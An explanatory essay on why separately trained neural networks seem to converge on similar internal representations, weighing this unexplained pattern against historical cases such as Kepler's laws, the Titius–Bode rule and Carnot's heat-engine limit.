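# Representational convergence and the laws that were found before their theories

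## What is representational convergence, and why compare it with Kepler's laws?

Representational convergence is the finding that separately trained neural networks arrange the same inputs in similar ways internally. A neural network is a program built from many simple numerical units. Training adjusts the connections between the units until the program does its task well, such as predicting the next word of a text or labelling a photograph. Nobody specifies how the network should encode a dog, so networks trained on different data for different tasks could each develop a different encoding. Yet researchers have found since the mid-2010s that the encodings often resemble one another. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) adds that in a few studies the resemblance grew as the networks became more capable.

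No agreed theory explains why representations converge. Earlier sciences also went long periods without explanations for patterns they had found. Early in the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described how the planets move, but Isaac Newton did not explain why until 1687. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before physicists had the laws of thermodynamics. People used these patterns in the meantime, often successfully. Some hopes for making AI safe depend on how far people can rely on convergence in the same way while it remains unexplained.

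### How researchers compare two networks

A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers it computes internally for that input. Each number measures how strongly one artificial neuron responds. Modern networks have thousands of neurons in each layer, and researchers usually study one layer at a time.

Researchers compare two networks by looking at the distances between the lists of numbers within each one. They measure how close the list for "dog" is to the list for "cat" in one network, do the same for many other pairs, and check whether the second network has the same pattern of distances. Ilia Sucholutsky, an AI researcher at New York University, described this method to Quanta Magazine as "measuring the similarity of similarities". Researchers don't compare the lists number by number because the lists may differ in length, and the tenth neuron of one network doesn't correspond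 to the tenth neuron of the other.

Suppose two tiny networks each receive four words. Network A computes two numbers per word and network B computes three (the values are made up):

| Word | List in A | Nearest neighbour in A | List in B | Nearest neighbour in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 5) | wolf | (4, 0, 0) | cat |
| wolf | (2, 5) | dog | (4, −2, 0) | dog |
| cat | (1, 3) | dog | (4, 1, 0) | dog |
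| jellyfish | (9, 0) | cat | (0, 3, 7) | cat |

The nearest neighbours match for wolf, cat and jellyfish but not for dog, which is closest to wolf in one network and to cat in the other. Three matches out of four give a similarity score, called the mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, of 0.75. In general, one takes the *k* nearest neighbours of each input in both networks, counts how many the two sets share, divides by *k*, and averages over all inputs.

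The score also depends on *k*. With *k* = 2, the same made-up numbers give 0.875, because the order of dog's two closest neighbours no longer counts and only jellyfish has less than full overlap. Unrelated networks also overlap by chance. With three candidates for nearest neighbour, they would match a third of the time, and with *k* = 2 their expected overlap would be two thirds. A raw score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score expected by chance.

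Another similarity score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall geometry of two networks' representations, so distant pairs of inputs count as well as close ones. Two networks can place the same inputs close together and still differ in overall geometry.

A vision network and a language network have no inputs in common, so to compare them, researchers feed a picture to the first and its caption to the second, and treat the pair as one input.

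### Two hypotheses about why

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared language and vision networks in this way, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They hypothesise that networks with different training data and objectives are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners know the world only by its shadows. A photograph of an apple and the word "apple" are both shadows of the same fruit, and on this view a network that models either kind of shadow well enough will end up modelling what casts it. They reason that the more tasks a network must handle, the fewer representations will work for all of them, so more general networks have less room to differ. They also acknowledge limits to the claim, since a picture can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech",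 and a network built for one narrow task may get by on shortcuts. They left open whether their highest score between language and vision, 0.16 out of 1, indicates strong or poor alignment. The measurements remain in dispute. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the convergence is limited to local neighbourhoods, while Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, hold that global convergence is still an open question.

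According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the researcher John Wentworth, the world itself favours certain summaries, so many kinds of mind will learn them. For example, nobody needs the position of every molecule to predict how a container of gas will affect its surroundings, because a few quantities such as temperature and pressure contain nearly all the information that matters at a distance. If most of the world is like this, then humans, neural networks and even aliens should arrive at roughly the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give the idea a mathematical form in *Natural Latents*. A natural latent is a variable that accounts for the dependence between parts of a system and can be recovered from any of several parts. Temperature is a natural latent for a gas in equilibrium. A thermometer gives the same reading in any chunk of the gas, and once the temperature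 is known, the molecules in one chunk provide no further information about the molecules in another.

The two hypotheses overlap, but the second is much bolder because it covers human minds and machines of any design. Convergence among today's networks is weaker evidence for it than it may seem, because besides learning about the same world, they share human-made training data, similar designs and similar hardware. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 essay, makes this point with an example from biology. Sharks and dolphins look alike because both had to swim fast through water, and both also happen to have a spine. Squid are ocean predators too, but they have no spine and look very different. Networks may likewise share concepts because they developed under similar pressures, and a change of design or training could end the resemblance.

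AI safety researchers care about convergence because shared concepts could help them monitor a network and set its goals. If a network has an internal concept of deception that matches the human one, researchers can hope to find it and watch for it, and a method that works on one network is more likely to work on the next. *Convergence of abstractions*, a page from a research group's agenda, describes the second use. If a system's model of the world contained an accurate enough representation of human values, engineers could build a simpler mechanism that "points" to that representation as its goal. The page calls this far from a sufficient plan. The plan would also fail badly if the network's version of human values matched ours only on the cases anyone had checked.

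### Regularities, theories and limits

An empirical regularity is a pattern established by measurement, whether or not anyone can explain it. An underlying theory derives the regularity from something more basic and lets people work out when it fails. For example, anyone with some weights and a ruler can establish Hooke's law, that a spring stretches in proportion to the load. Physicists can derive this proportionality for small stretches from the forces between atoms, which also explain why it fails for large ones.

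A regularity's domain of validity is the range of conditions in which it holds to a stated accuracy. For example, a spring might follow Hooke's law to within one per cent up to one load and to within ten per cent up to a heavier one. Which load counts as the limit depends on what the spring is for.

Inputs or conditions are out-of-distribution when they are unlike the data used to train a network or measure a regularity. A convergence result from one dataset may not carry over to another, as Christopher Wolfram, a computer scientist who has studied similarity between language models, told Quanta Magazine: "Who knows what would happen if you did some weirder dataset?"

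An adversarial input is one that somebody chooses to make a system fail. Standard image classifiers label ordinary photographs of apples the same way people do, but as *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes, a change that people barely notice can make a classifier confidently label the apple a toaster. Adversarial inputs are worse than unfamiliar ones because someone is searching for them. An attacker needs to find only one input that makes the system fail, even if such inputs are so rare, say one in a million, that ordinary users may never encounter them.

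### The comparison with physics

The most developed version of the comparison comes from Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They argue that a physics-like theory of how networks learn is starting to emerge, and they match five kinds of work on neural networks with five habits of physics. In simplified form:

| Kind of work | In neural networks | In physics |
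|---|---|---|
| Cases with exact solutions | networks without non-linear steps | the hydrogen atom |
| Simplifying limits | infinitely wide or deep networks | infinitely many particles |
| Simple empirical laws | scaling laws | the laws of Kepler, Boyle, Ohm and others |
| Study of a system's settings | rules for adjusting training as networks grow | orderly and chaotic regimes |
| Universal phenomena | shared representations across models | critical phenomena |

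A scaling law is a formula, usually a power law, that relates a network's error to its size or to the amount of data or computation used to train it. Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to Kepler's laws because people found both by measurement, before they had a theory to explain them. People also found Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas, and Ohm's law, which relates voltage and current, this way. Physicists later explained Kepler's, Boyle's and Ohm's laws, but nobody can yet robustly predict the exponents in scaling laws from the data and the network's design.

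Convergence is in a different row, paired with critical phenomena. These are what happens to matter at certain tipping points, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism. Near such points, quite different materials follow the same mathematical laws. Physicists explain this with a technique called the renormalisation group, which shows that most microscopic details have less and less effect at larger scales. Convergence is similar in that different ingredients produce the same large-scale result. Simon and colleagues find this encouraging, because behaviour common to many systems should depend mainly on what all those systems share, and so should have a simpler description than any one of them.

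Comparing convergence with Kepler's laws somewhat overstates how precise convergence is. Kepler's third law gives a planet's period from the size of its orbit, but no comparable formula gives the similarity score of two networks. Researchers have found a tendency and disagree about how to measure it, and Simon and colleagues list as an open problem in what sense large models learn similar representations. The comparison is still useful because both cases raise the same practical question of what people can do with a pattern they cannot explain.

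### Use it now, or explain it first?

The optimistic answer has a well-known precedent. In 2017 the machine-learning researcher Ali Rahimi compared the field to alchemy, complaining that people used methods they did not understand. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, replied the next day, as Synced (2017) reported, and called the comparison insulting and wrong. In the history of technology, LeCun wrote, "the engineering artifacts have almost always preceded the theoretical understanding". Applied to convergence, the argument runs:

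1. Engineers built working telescopes, steam engines and aeroplanes before anyone had the theory behind them.
2. They could do so because a pattern that has held in many tests is a good guide to similar cases, explained or not.
3. Researchers have found convergence across many networks, designs and kinds of data.
4. So people can use convergence now, in cases like the tested ones, and let the theory follow.

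Using convergence before it is explained may even help researchers find the theory. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), the laws of thermodynamics became apparent only after a long and confused period of building and improving steam engines. Convergence already has some uses. In 2025, researchers devised a way to translate one language model's internal representations of sentences into another's. Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia told Quanta Magazine that "you can't reduce a trillion-parameter system to simple explanations". Waiting for an explanation before using convergence could therefore take a very long time, and if Clune is right, the explanation may never come.

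One objection is that the engineers were less ignorant than premise 1 suggests. A critic named Gilbert, quoted by VentureBeat, argued that engineering of this kind historically rested on natural science, which deep learning lacks. A more serious worry, probably, concerns premise 2. An engine that does not work stops, or bursts, and its owner finds out. A network whose concept of harm differs slightly from the human one can pass every test and give no sign of the difference. The opposing argument starts there:

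1. Measurements show where a pattern has held so far. They do not show where it stops.
2. In past sciences, only an underlying theory let people know in advance where a pattern would fail.
3. The safety uses of convergence lie largely beyond the measured range: networks more capable than any yet tested, unfamiliar situations, and people or machines searching for the gaps.
4. So someone must explain convergence before anyone relies on it for safety.

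*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* supports the third premise by arguing that convergence can be "real, useful, and empirically robust" and still break under a new design or strong optimisation. Wentworth and Lorell think shared concepts are largely the default, but they also say that the mathematical foundations for robust guarantees have been missing, and they try to supply some with their theorems. The second premise is shakier. It is a historical claim, and the word "only" makes it a strong one, since people have also found limits by testing things until they broke.

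The two arguments conflict less than their slogans do. Someone could accept convergence as a research tool today, when a mistake wastes an experiment, and still refuse to rely on it for the safety of a powerful system. The remaining disagreement is about which uses count as "similar cases", and whether anything short of a theory can settle that.

History can help if we ask what people gained once they had a theory for each old regularity. We can look for three guarantees. The first is known limits, which means that people could say beforehand where the pattern would stop holding and how large the error would be. The second is reach into new conditions, which means that they could make correct predictions where nobody had measured yet. The third is resistance to attack, which means that the pattern held even when somebody was trying to break it. Astronomy offers little evidence about the third,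 because nobody was trying to make the planets deviate from Kepler's laws.

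## What did Newton's theory add to Kepler's laws?

Kepler's laws describe how a planet moves around the Sun:

1. The planet's orbit is an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, a point to one side of the centre.
2. The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the planet moves faster when it is nearer the Sun.
3. The square of the planet's period (the time it takes to go round once) is proportional to the cube of its mean distance from the Sun.

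For example, Jupiter is on average 5.20 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. The cube of 5.20 is about 140.6, and the square root of that is 11.86, so Jupiter should take 11.86 years to orbit the Sun, which matches the observed period.

### What people could do with the laws alone

Kepler derived his laws from the observations of Tycho Brahe, a Danish astronomer who spent decades measuring the positions of the planets without a telescope. Astronomers give such positions in degrees, which are divided into 60 arcminutes, each of which is divided into 60 arcseconds. The full Moon is about 30 arcminutes wide.

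Tycho set Kepler to work on Mars. As the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Johannes Kepler* (2008) recounts, Kepler began with a circular orbit, and after at least seventy trials he could give the planet's direction from the Sun to within 2 arcminutes. But the model gave the wrong distances for Mars, and when he shifted the circle to correct the distances, the directions were wrong by up to 8 arcminutes. Kepler trusted Tycho's measurements enough to abandon the circle, and later wrote that those 8 arcminutes had led to "a total reformation of astronomy".

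Kepler's second law began as a shortcut. He believed that a planet's speed was inversely proportional to its distance from the Sun, so to find the planet's position he had to add up long series of distances. He used the area swept out by the line from the Sun to the planet instead, which worked, though he knew it was mathematically objectionable. He reached the ellipse, his first law, in 1605 after a long struggle with an egg-shaped curve, and published both laws in 1609. The third law followed in 1619, in a book about the musical harmonies of the planets.

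Kepler's explanation for the laws was wrong. He thought the Sun rotated and pushed the planets around their orbits by a kind of magnetism. To derive the third law from this mechanism, he had to assume that planets farther from the Sun were less dense by exactly the amount required.

Kepler's predictions were good anyway. In *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, Gingerich (1975) used a computer to work out where the planets were in the sixteenth century and compared this with the tables of the time. The tables misplaced Mars by as much as 5 degrees, ten times the width of the Moon. Errors this large occurred both in tables that followed Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, and in those that followed Copernicus, so putting the Sun at the centre had not made the predictions better. Kepler's Rudolphine Tables of 1627 reduced the errors to arcminutes, though historians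 disagree about how much of this improvement came from his laws and how much from Tycho's better data. In 1631 Pierre Gassendi watched Mercury cross the face of the Sun on the day Kepler had predicted.

So people could rely on these patterns for decades with only a false explanation of them, but they could not tell which patterns were right. The philosopher of science George Smith, in *Closing the Loop*, lists seven methods of calculating orbits that Newton knew by about 1680. All seven used ellipses and were accurate to about 5 arcminutes, but only two used Kepler's area rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton’s Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, astronomers were therefore mainly asking which method to prefer, and hardly anyone was asking why Kepler's held. Even the ellipse was uncertain, because for every planet except Mercury and Mars, nobody could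 have detected the difference between an ellipse and an off-centre circle.

### The third law, derived and corrected

Under Newton's law of gravitation, two bodies attract each other with a force proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Kepler's third law follows in a few steps if the orbit is a circle. Let the Sun have mass M and the planet mass m, let a be the distance between them, and let G be the constant that sets the strength of gravity.

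1. The force between them is GMm/a².
2. Both bodies circle their common centre of mass. The planet's distance from that point is r = aM/(M + m), slightly less than a, because the Sun moves a little too.
3. To keep a mass m on a circle of radius r with period T takes a force of 4π²mr/T².
4. Gravity supplies this force, so GMm/a² = 4π²maM/(T²(M + m)).
5. Cancelling and rearranging gives T² = 4π²a³/(G(M + m)).

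Newton proved that the same relation holds for ellipses, with a as half the long axis.

This is Kepler's third law, except that T² is proportional to a³ only if M + m is the same for every planet, and M + m varies slightly. Jupiter's mass is about 1/1047 of the Sun's, which makes M + m about 0.1 per cent larger and the period about 0.05 per cent shorter. Jupiter completes its twelve-year orbit about two days sooner than a planet of negligible mass would at the same distance. For Earth, the correction is about 47 seconds a year.

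Kepler could not have known this, because his law contains no masses. With better instruments, he might have found a small misfit for Jupiter, but he would not have known whether to expect one for Saturn. With Newton's formula, anyone who knows a planet's mass can calculate how far off Kepler's third law will be for that planet before measuring the error.

The formula can also be used to calculate masses. It applies to a moon orbiting Jupiter as it does to a planet orbiting the Sun, with Jupiter's mass in place of M. If periods are in years and distances are in multiples of Earth's distance from the Sun, then a³/T² is the mass of the central body as a fraction of the Sun's. Jupiter's moon Callisto has a = 0.012585 and T = 0.04569, so Jupiter's mass is 1/1047 of the Sun's.

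The theory also gave a reason to choose among the seven methods. With it, Newton could state that the area rule would be exactly true if the only force on a planet were a pull towards the Sun. Smith points out that none of the rival methods would be exact in that case. The real solar system doesn't meet this condition, because the planets also attract one another. Newton saw this early. "Each time a planet revolves it traces a fresh orbit", he wrote in a passage that stayed unpublished for two centuries, and he doubted that anyone could calculate the true motions exactly.

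### A 900-year cycle in 200 years of data

In the preface to the Rudolphine Tables, Kepler wondered whether the orbits of Jupiter, Saturn and Mars were stable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Newton’s Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*. By the early eighteenth century it was clear that Jupiter and Saturn were straying from their predicted places. Edmond Halley's tables treated the change as a steady drift that would continue forever.

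The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found the real cause in 1785. Smith gives a simplified account of it:

1. Jupiter overtakes Saturn about every twenty years. As it approaches, Saturn's pull speeds Jupiter up and Jupiter's pull slows Saturn down. After it has passed, both effects reverse.
2. If the orbits were circles with the same centre, the two halves would cancel, and Newton had assumed that they did. But the orbits are slightly off-centre ellipses, so the planets are a little closer on one side of the meeting than on the other, and a small push is left over.
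3. Between meetings, Saturn travels slightly more than two thirds of the way round its orbit. Two out of every three meetings therefore fall on the same side of the orbits, where the leftover pushes have the same direction, and they add up.
4. Because it is slightly more than two thirds, the meeting places creep round. After about 450 years, most of them fall on the other side and the drift reverses.

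The full cycle lasts nearly 900 years. At its peak, it shifts Saturn's position in the sky by 60 arcminutes, twice the apparent width of the Moon, and Jupiter's by almost half as much. Astronomers had only about two centuries of good observations, which also included other, smaller disturbances. They could hardly have found a 900-year cycle by fitting curves to those observations, and a curve that fitted them well could have been badly wrong about the next two centuries.

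However, Laplace's answer came 98 years after Newton published his theory, so having a theory is different from knowing what follows from it. A worse example is the Moon, whose orbit slowly turns. For about sixty years, Newton's theory seemed to give only half the observed rate. In the 1740s the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut proposed adding a term to the law of gravity to make up the difference, but he then discovered that the law was correct and that everyone had stopped the calculation too early.

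By the end of the nineteenth century, astronomers had learned to do the calculations Newton's theory required and could predict the planets' positions to within 2 or 3 arcseconds. Smith puts this at about a hundred times better than anyone could do with Kepler's rules.

### Comets, tides and an unseen planet

The second guarantee was that the theory would apply in new conditions, and this is where it differed most from Kepler's laws. Kepler did not apply his laws to comets, which he thought travelled in straight lines. Halley used observations that Kepler had recorded in a book on comets to show that the comet of 1607 returned about every 76 years. Clairaut then calculated how much Jupiter and Saturn would delay its next return, and predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun in mid-April 1759, give or take a month. Observers saw it again at Christmas 1758, and it passed closest to the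 Sun on 13 March 1759.

The tides are even further from anything in Kepler's laws. In Newton's theory, the Moon pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on the far side, and this difference produces a force on the oceans. The force depends on the Moon's mass, which Jean d'Alembert inferred in 1749 from an 18-year wobble of the Earth's axis. Laplace later calculated the tides successfully, which also supported d'Alembert's figure. Kepler had guessed in 1609 that the Moon's attraction causes the tides, but he had no theory that committed him to this guess, and he later preferred to think of the tides as the breathing of a living Earth.

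The most famous success of Newton's theory was the prediction of Neptune. William Herschel had discovered Uranus in 1781, and by the mid-1840s it was 120 arcseconds from its calculated position, even after astronomers had allowed for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. Some suggested that gravity might follow a slightly different law beyond Saturn. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England instead assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and separately calculated where it should be. In September 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope in Berlin at Le Verrier's position and found Neptune within a degree of it.

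There was some luck in this. Both men had given Neptune an orbit that was much too elongated and a mass that was much too large. Smith explains that they got the direction right mostly because the observations were made on either side of 1821, the year in which Uranus passed Neptune. Still, nobody could have found Neptune from Kepler's laws, because when a planet departs from a curve fitted to its past positions, the curve may simply be the wrong shape. A departure from a correct calculation with Newton's law means that either the law is wrong or the calculation leaves out something in the solar system, which astronomers could then look for.

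### Where Newton's theory failed

Le Verrier then applied the same reasoning to Mercury. The long axis of Mercury's orbit turns by about 575 arcseconds a century relative to the stars. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 532 of these, which leaves 43 unexplained. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed that another planet, or a group of small bodies, circled the Sun inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor reported seeing such a planet, and astronomers named it Vulcan. They searched for it for decades, especially during eclipses, when the Moon hides the Sun's glare, but never found it.

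In 1915 Albert Einstein derived the missing amount from general relativity, a new theory of gravity. According to this theory, even a planet with no neighbours has an orbit that turns, by an angle of

6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²))

in each revolution, where c is the speed of light and e measures how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to about 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury goes round 415 times in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds. For Earth the figure is under 4, because a is larger and Earth completes fewer orbits. Einstein's theory thus did for Newton's what Newton's had done for Kepler's laws, by giving the size of the error and the places where it would matter.

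Le Verrier was wrong about Vulcan, but his search for it was reasonable, since he had correctly predicted Neptune by the same reasoning. Smith finds only one short period when astronomers recognised no discrepancy between Newton's theory and observation, from 1788 until Uranus departed from its predicted orbit about thirty years later. Of the discrepancies astronomers found, only Mercury's counted against the theory in the end, and nothing in the theory indicated beforehand that it would fail there.

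This matters for the claim that only an underlying theory lets people know in advance where a pattern will fail. Newton's theory successfully showed where Kepler's laws would fail, but people had to discover its own limit by measurement. Someone who demands a theory of representational convergence before relying on convergence should therefore expect that theory to have undiscovered limits too. The theory may still hold much more widely than the pattern it explains, as Newton's did. Einstein's theory changed the predicted rotation of Mercury's orbit by 43 arcseconds a century, but Newton's prediction of Neptune and explanation of the motions of Jupiter and Saturn still held.

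### Two regularities that died

Kepler's laws are an easy example to choose because they lasted. People tend to forget the patterns that looked just as good and later failed, and this survivorship bias makes unexplained patterns look more trustworthy than they were. Kepler himself provides a good correction.

In 1596, before he had met Tycho, Kepler published an explanation of why there were exactly six planets. There are five regular solids, shapes such as the cube whose faces are all identical regular polygons. Kepler imagined the planets' orbits on six spheres, one inside another, with one solid fitted into each of the five gaps. Each solid then fixes the ratio between the sphere that just fits inside it and the sphere that just encloses it. He compared these ratios with the ones from Copernicus:

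| Gap | Solid | Ratio from the solid | Ratio from Copernicus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn to Jupiter | cube | 0.577 | 0.635 |
| Jupiter to Mars | tetrahedron | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Mars to Earth | dodecahedron | 0.795 | 0.757 |
| Earth to Venus | icosahedron | 0.795 | 0.794 |
| Venus to Mercury | octahedron | 0.577, changed to 0.707 | 0.723 |

Two of the five agree almost perfectly. The octahedron did not work for Mercury, so Kepler used a different sphere that fits inside the square formed by four of the octahedron's edges. With this change, everything except Jupiter fits within about 5 per cent, and Kepler excused Jupiter's mismatch because the planet was so far away. The same book contains his first attempt at a rule connecting periods with distances, which was also wrong. He published the right one 23 years later.

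Kepler never gave up his model of the planets based on the regular solids. He published a second edition of the book 25 years after the first, as Thinking 3D's *Johannes Kepler’s Mysterium Cosmographicum* notes. The model failed when Uranus was discovered, because seven planets would need six regular solids between them and only five exist.

Uranus was a triumph for another pattern, the Titius–Bode rule, which two German astronomers had made known in the 1760s and 1770s. It gives a planet's distance from the Sun, in multiples of Earth's, as

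distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. For Mercury one leaves out the second term.

| Body | n | Rule | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | none | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Venus | 0 | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 2 | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| Ceres (found 1801) | 3 | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| Jupiter | 4 | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 5 | 10.0 | 9.58 |
| Uranus (found 1781) | 6 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
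| Neptune (found 1846) | 7 | 38.8 | 30.1 |

When Titius and Bode published the rule, nobody knew of Uranus, or of anything between Mars and Jupiter. Uranus, when it was discovered, was within about 2 per cent of the next distance in the series. Astronomers took the gap at 2.8 seriously enough to organise a search, and in 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres, the largest of the asteroids, almost exactly there. Le Verrier and Adams both started from the rule when they guessed the distance of the still unseen Neptune, which helps to explain why their orbits were too large. Neptune is more than a fifth closer to the Sun than the rule predicted.

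Hayes and Tremaine (1997), in *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws*, tested whether the rule's fit to our solar system was significant. They had a computer place nine planets at random distances, and threw out systems in which neighbours were too close for their orbits to be stable. They made 4,096 systems for each of several standards of "too close", and fitted a general version of the rule to each system. With the stricter standards, the random systems fitted about as well as our own. This is because a planet farther out clears a proportionally wider space around itself, so tightly packed planets end up at distances that grow by a roughly constant factor.

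When Hayes and Tremaine allowed the usual exceptions, one gap and up to three ignored planets, our solar system's misfit was ten to thirty times smaller than the average for random systems. But people had chosen those exceptions to suit our solar system, and Hayes and Tremaine think the advantage would disappear with different ones. They conclude that the Titius-Bode rule means only that stable planetary systems tend to be regularly spaced. *Exponential distance relation (aka Titius-Bode rule) in extra solar planetary systems* (2023), which compares planets around other stars with 4,000 random systems, also accepts that realistic random systems fit about as well as some real ones.

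### Could anyone have told the difference beforehand?

According to William Whewell, a nineteenth-century historian of science, Kepler considered his mistaken law of the solids as remarkable and certain as the other three, so his confidence was no guide to which laws were right. Having an explanation didn't help either. Kepler found the solids a beautiful explanation because he believed God had built the heavens out of geometry. His only explanation for the ellipse was a magnetic Sun. An astronomer in 1620 who refused to trust any pattern without a satisfying theory might well have kept the solids and doubted the ellipse.

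Successful prediction is not a sufficient test, because the Titius–Bode rule passed it twice. *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, an essay on prediction and explanation, argues that Newton could explain Kepler's laws because they were simple equations, unlike a black box that only gives predictions. This seems to explain why the laws were ready for a theory, but simplicity is not a sufficient test either, because the Titius–Bode rule is just as simple and fits on one line.

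Counting the free choices would have helped more. Kepler could arrange five solids in 120 orders, and he had only five ratios to match. The Titius–Bode rule used three adjustable numbers, an empty place and special treatment for Mercury to fit six planets. Kepler's third law fits the same six with a single exponent. The statistician Bradley Efron, whom Hayes and Tremaine quote, called the Titius–Bode problem "fitting a three-parameter curve of uncertain form to ten points with three exceptions". Even so, statisticians disagreed about the rule. I. J. Good calculated in 1969 that the evidence favoured a real law by a factor of at least 300. Two years later, Efron repeated the analysis with a different assumption about what chance would produce and got a factor of 1.6. Similarity scores between neural networks also depend on the chance level chosen.

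Another useful check was whether the misfit was larger than the errors of measurement. The ellipse and the area rule matched Tycho's data to within arcminutes, which was about the limit of what anyone could measure. The solids were off by 5 per cent or more, an error Kepler could no longer ignore once he had Tycho's observations. By 1621, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Johannes Kepler* describes, he accepted that the solids could not explain how off-centre the orbits were, and used musical harmonies to explain that instead. The Titius–Bode rule missed Mars by 5 per cent from the start, when astronomers knew the distance far more accurately than that. This check can show that a pattern is already failing and that people are making excuses for it, but it can't show that a pattern is exact, since the third law is also off, by two days for Jupiter.

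Before Newton, the best test available was probably to look for the same pattern somewhere else. Jupiter's moons obey the third law among themselves, as Kepler pointed out in the 1620s, and astronomers later found that Saturn's do too. These are separate systems, with different central bodies and very different sizes, and nobody had adjusted the law to fit them. The Titius–Bode rule could be checked against only one planetary system until the 1990s. Neural networks that share training data and designs are less independent than the systems of Jupiter, Saturn and the Sun, so finding convergence in ten networks may be closer to measuring one system repeatedly than to running ten separate tests.

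## What did statistical mechanics add to thermodynamics?

Kepler's laws turned out to be slightly wrong once astronomers had a theory of them, but the main law of heat engines, which limits their efficiency, has held up better. The French engineer Sadi Carnot found it in 1824 using a mistaken theory of heat. Physicists repaired his argument around 1850, and no engine has exceeded his limit since. Thermodynamics, the science of heat, work and temperature, grew out of this law, and people used it for decades while they still disagreed about whether atoms existed. Its underlying theory, statistical mechanics, came later and derives the laws of heat from the motions of enormous numbers of molecules.

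### An exact limit from a wrong theory

By the 1820s steam engines drained mines and drove ships, but engineers were still improving them "almost by chance", as Carnot complained in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire*. He wanted to know whether the work an engine could get from heat had a limit, and whether air or alcohol vapour would do better than steam.

Like most physicists of his time, Carnot thought of heat as caloric, a substance that could not be created or destroyed. On this view, an engine worked like a water wheel. Caloric did work as it fell from the hot boiler to the cold condenser, and none of it was lost on the way.

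Carnot imagined an ideal engine, a cylinder of air with a piston:

1. The air touches a hot body and expands, taking in heat and staying at the hot body's temperature.
2. Away from the hot body, the air goes on expanding and cools to the temperature of a cold body.
3. The air touches the cold body while the piston compresses it. It gives off heat and stays at the cold body's temperature.
4. Away from the cold body, the piston compresses the air further until it is as hot as it was at the start.

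The air is hotter while it expands than while the piston compresses it, so it pushes harder on the piston during expansion, and the engine does work overall. Heat never flows directly between bodies at different temperatures, which would waste its potential to do work. The engine can also run backwards, using work to move heat from the cold body to the hot one, as a refrigerator does.

Suppose an engine got more work than Carnot's out of the same fall of heat. Part of that work could drive Carnot's engine backwards and lift all the heat back up. Both bodies would end as they started, with some work left over, and this could be repeated forever. Carnot rejected this because it would be perpetual motion, which nobody had ever achieved. He concluded that no engine could do better than his, whatever substance it used, and that the limit depended only on the two temperatures.

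The mistake is in lifting "all the heat". In the 1840s Julius Robert Mayer and James Joule established that heat and work turn into each other at a fixed rate, so an engine must use up some heat to do work. Carnot himself had doubts, and wrote that the principles of the theory of heat "require the most careful examination". The German physicist Rudolf Clausius corrected the theory in 1850, narrowly ahead of William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, according to *W. J. M. Rankine and the Rise of Thermodynamics*. *Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (De Oliveira, 2025) describes the correction as splitting Carnot's principle in two. Clausius dropped the claim that the heat given off equals the heat taken in, but kept the claim that the work an ideal engine does per unit of heat taken in depends only on the two temperatures.

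To defend this he needed a new premise, that heat never passes from a colder body to a hotter one unless something else changes as well. This is now called the second law of thermodynamics. If the limit were 21 per cent and someone had an engine that reached 25, it could take 84 units of heat from the hot body, do 21 units of work and discard the other 63 to the cold body. That work could drive an ideal engine backwards, taking 79 units from the cold body and delivering 100 to the hot one. Together, the two engines would have moved 16 units from cold to hot with nothing else changed, which contradicts the premise.

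The size of the limit follows from how engines combine. An ideal engine takes in heat Q₁ at the hot temperature and gives off Q₂ at the cold one.

1. The ratio Q₂/Q₁ depends only on the two temperatures.
2. If a second ideal engine takes in the heat that the first gives off, the pair works as a single ideal engine, so the two ratios must multiply to give the ratio for the pair.
3. This is possible only if each temperature has a number T such that Q₂/Q₁ = T₂/T₁. On the usual scale, these numbers are temperatures in kelvins, counted from absolute zero.
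4. The work is Q₁ − Q₂, so the fraction of the heat that becomes work is 1 − T₂/T₁.

Temperature on this scale does not depend on mercury, alcohol or any other substance, which early thermometers could not offer.

With a boiler at 100 °C (373 K) and a condenser at 20 °C (293 K), the limit is 1 − 293/373 = 0.214, so even a perfect engine would turn only about 21 per cent of its heat into work. The first steam engines managed about half a per cent. Heating the boiler to 180 °C, which needs steam at about ten atmospheres, would increase the limit to 35 per cent.

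Heat divided by temperature, rather than heat itself, passes through the ideal engine unchanged. If 100 units of heat go in at 373 K, about 78.6 come out at 293 K, and the ratio is 0.268 in both cases. Clausius later named this quantity entropy. In real engines, which have friction and leak heat, the total entropy of the engine and its surroundings increases. *A simple model for Carnot heat engines* (2008) argues that Carnot meant entropy when he wrote "calorique", which would make the water wheel an excellent comparison. But Carnot stated in a footnote that he used "quantity of caloric" and "quantity of heat" interchangeably.

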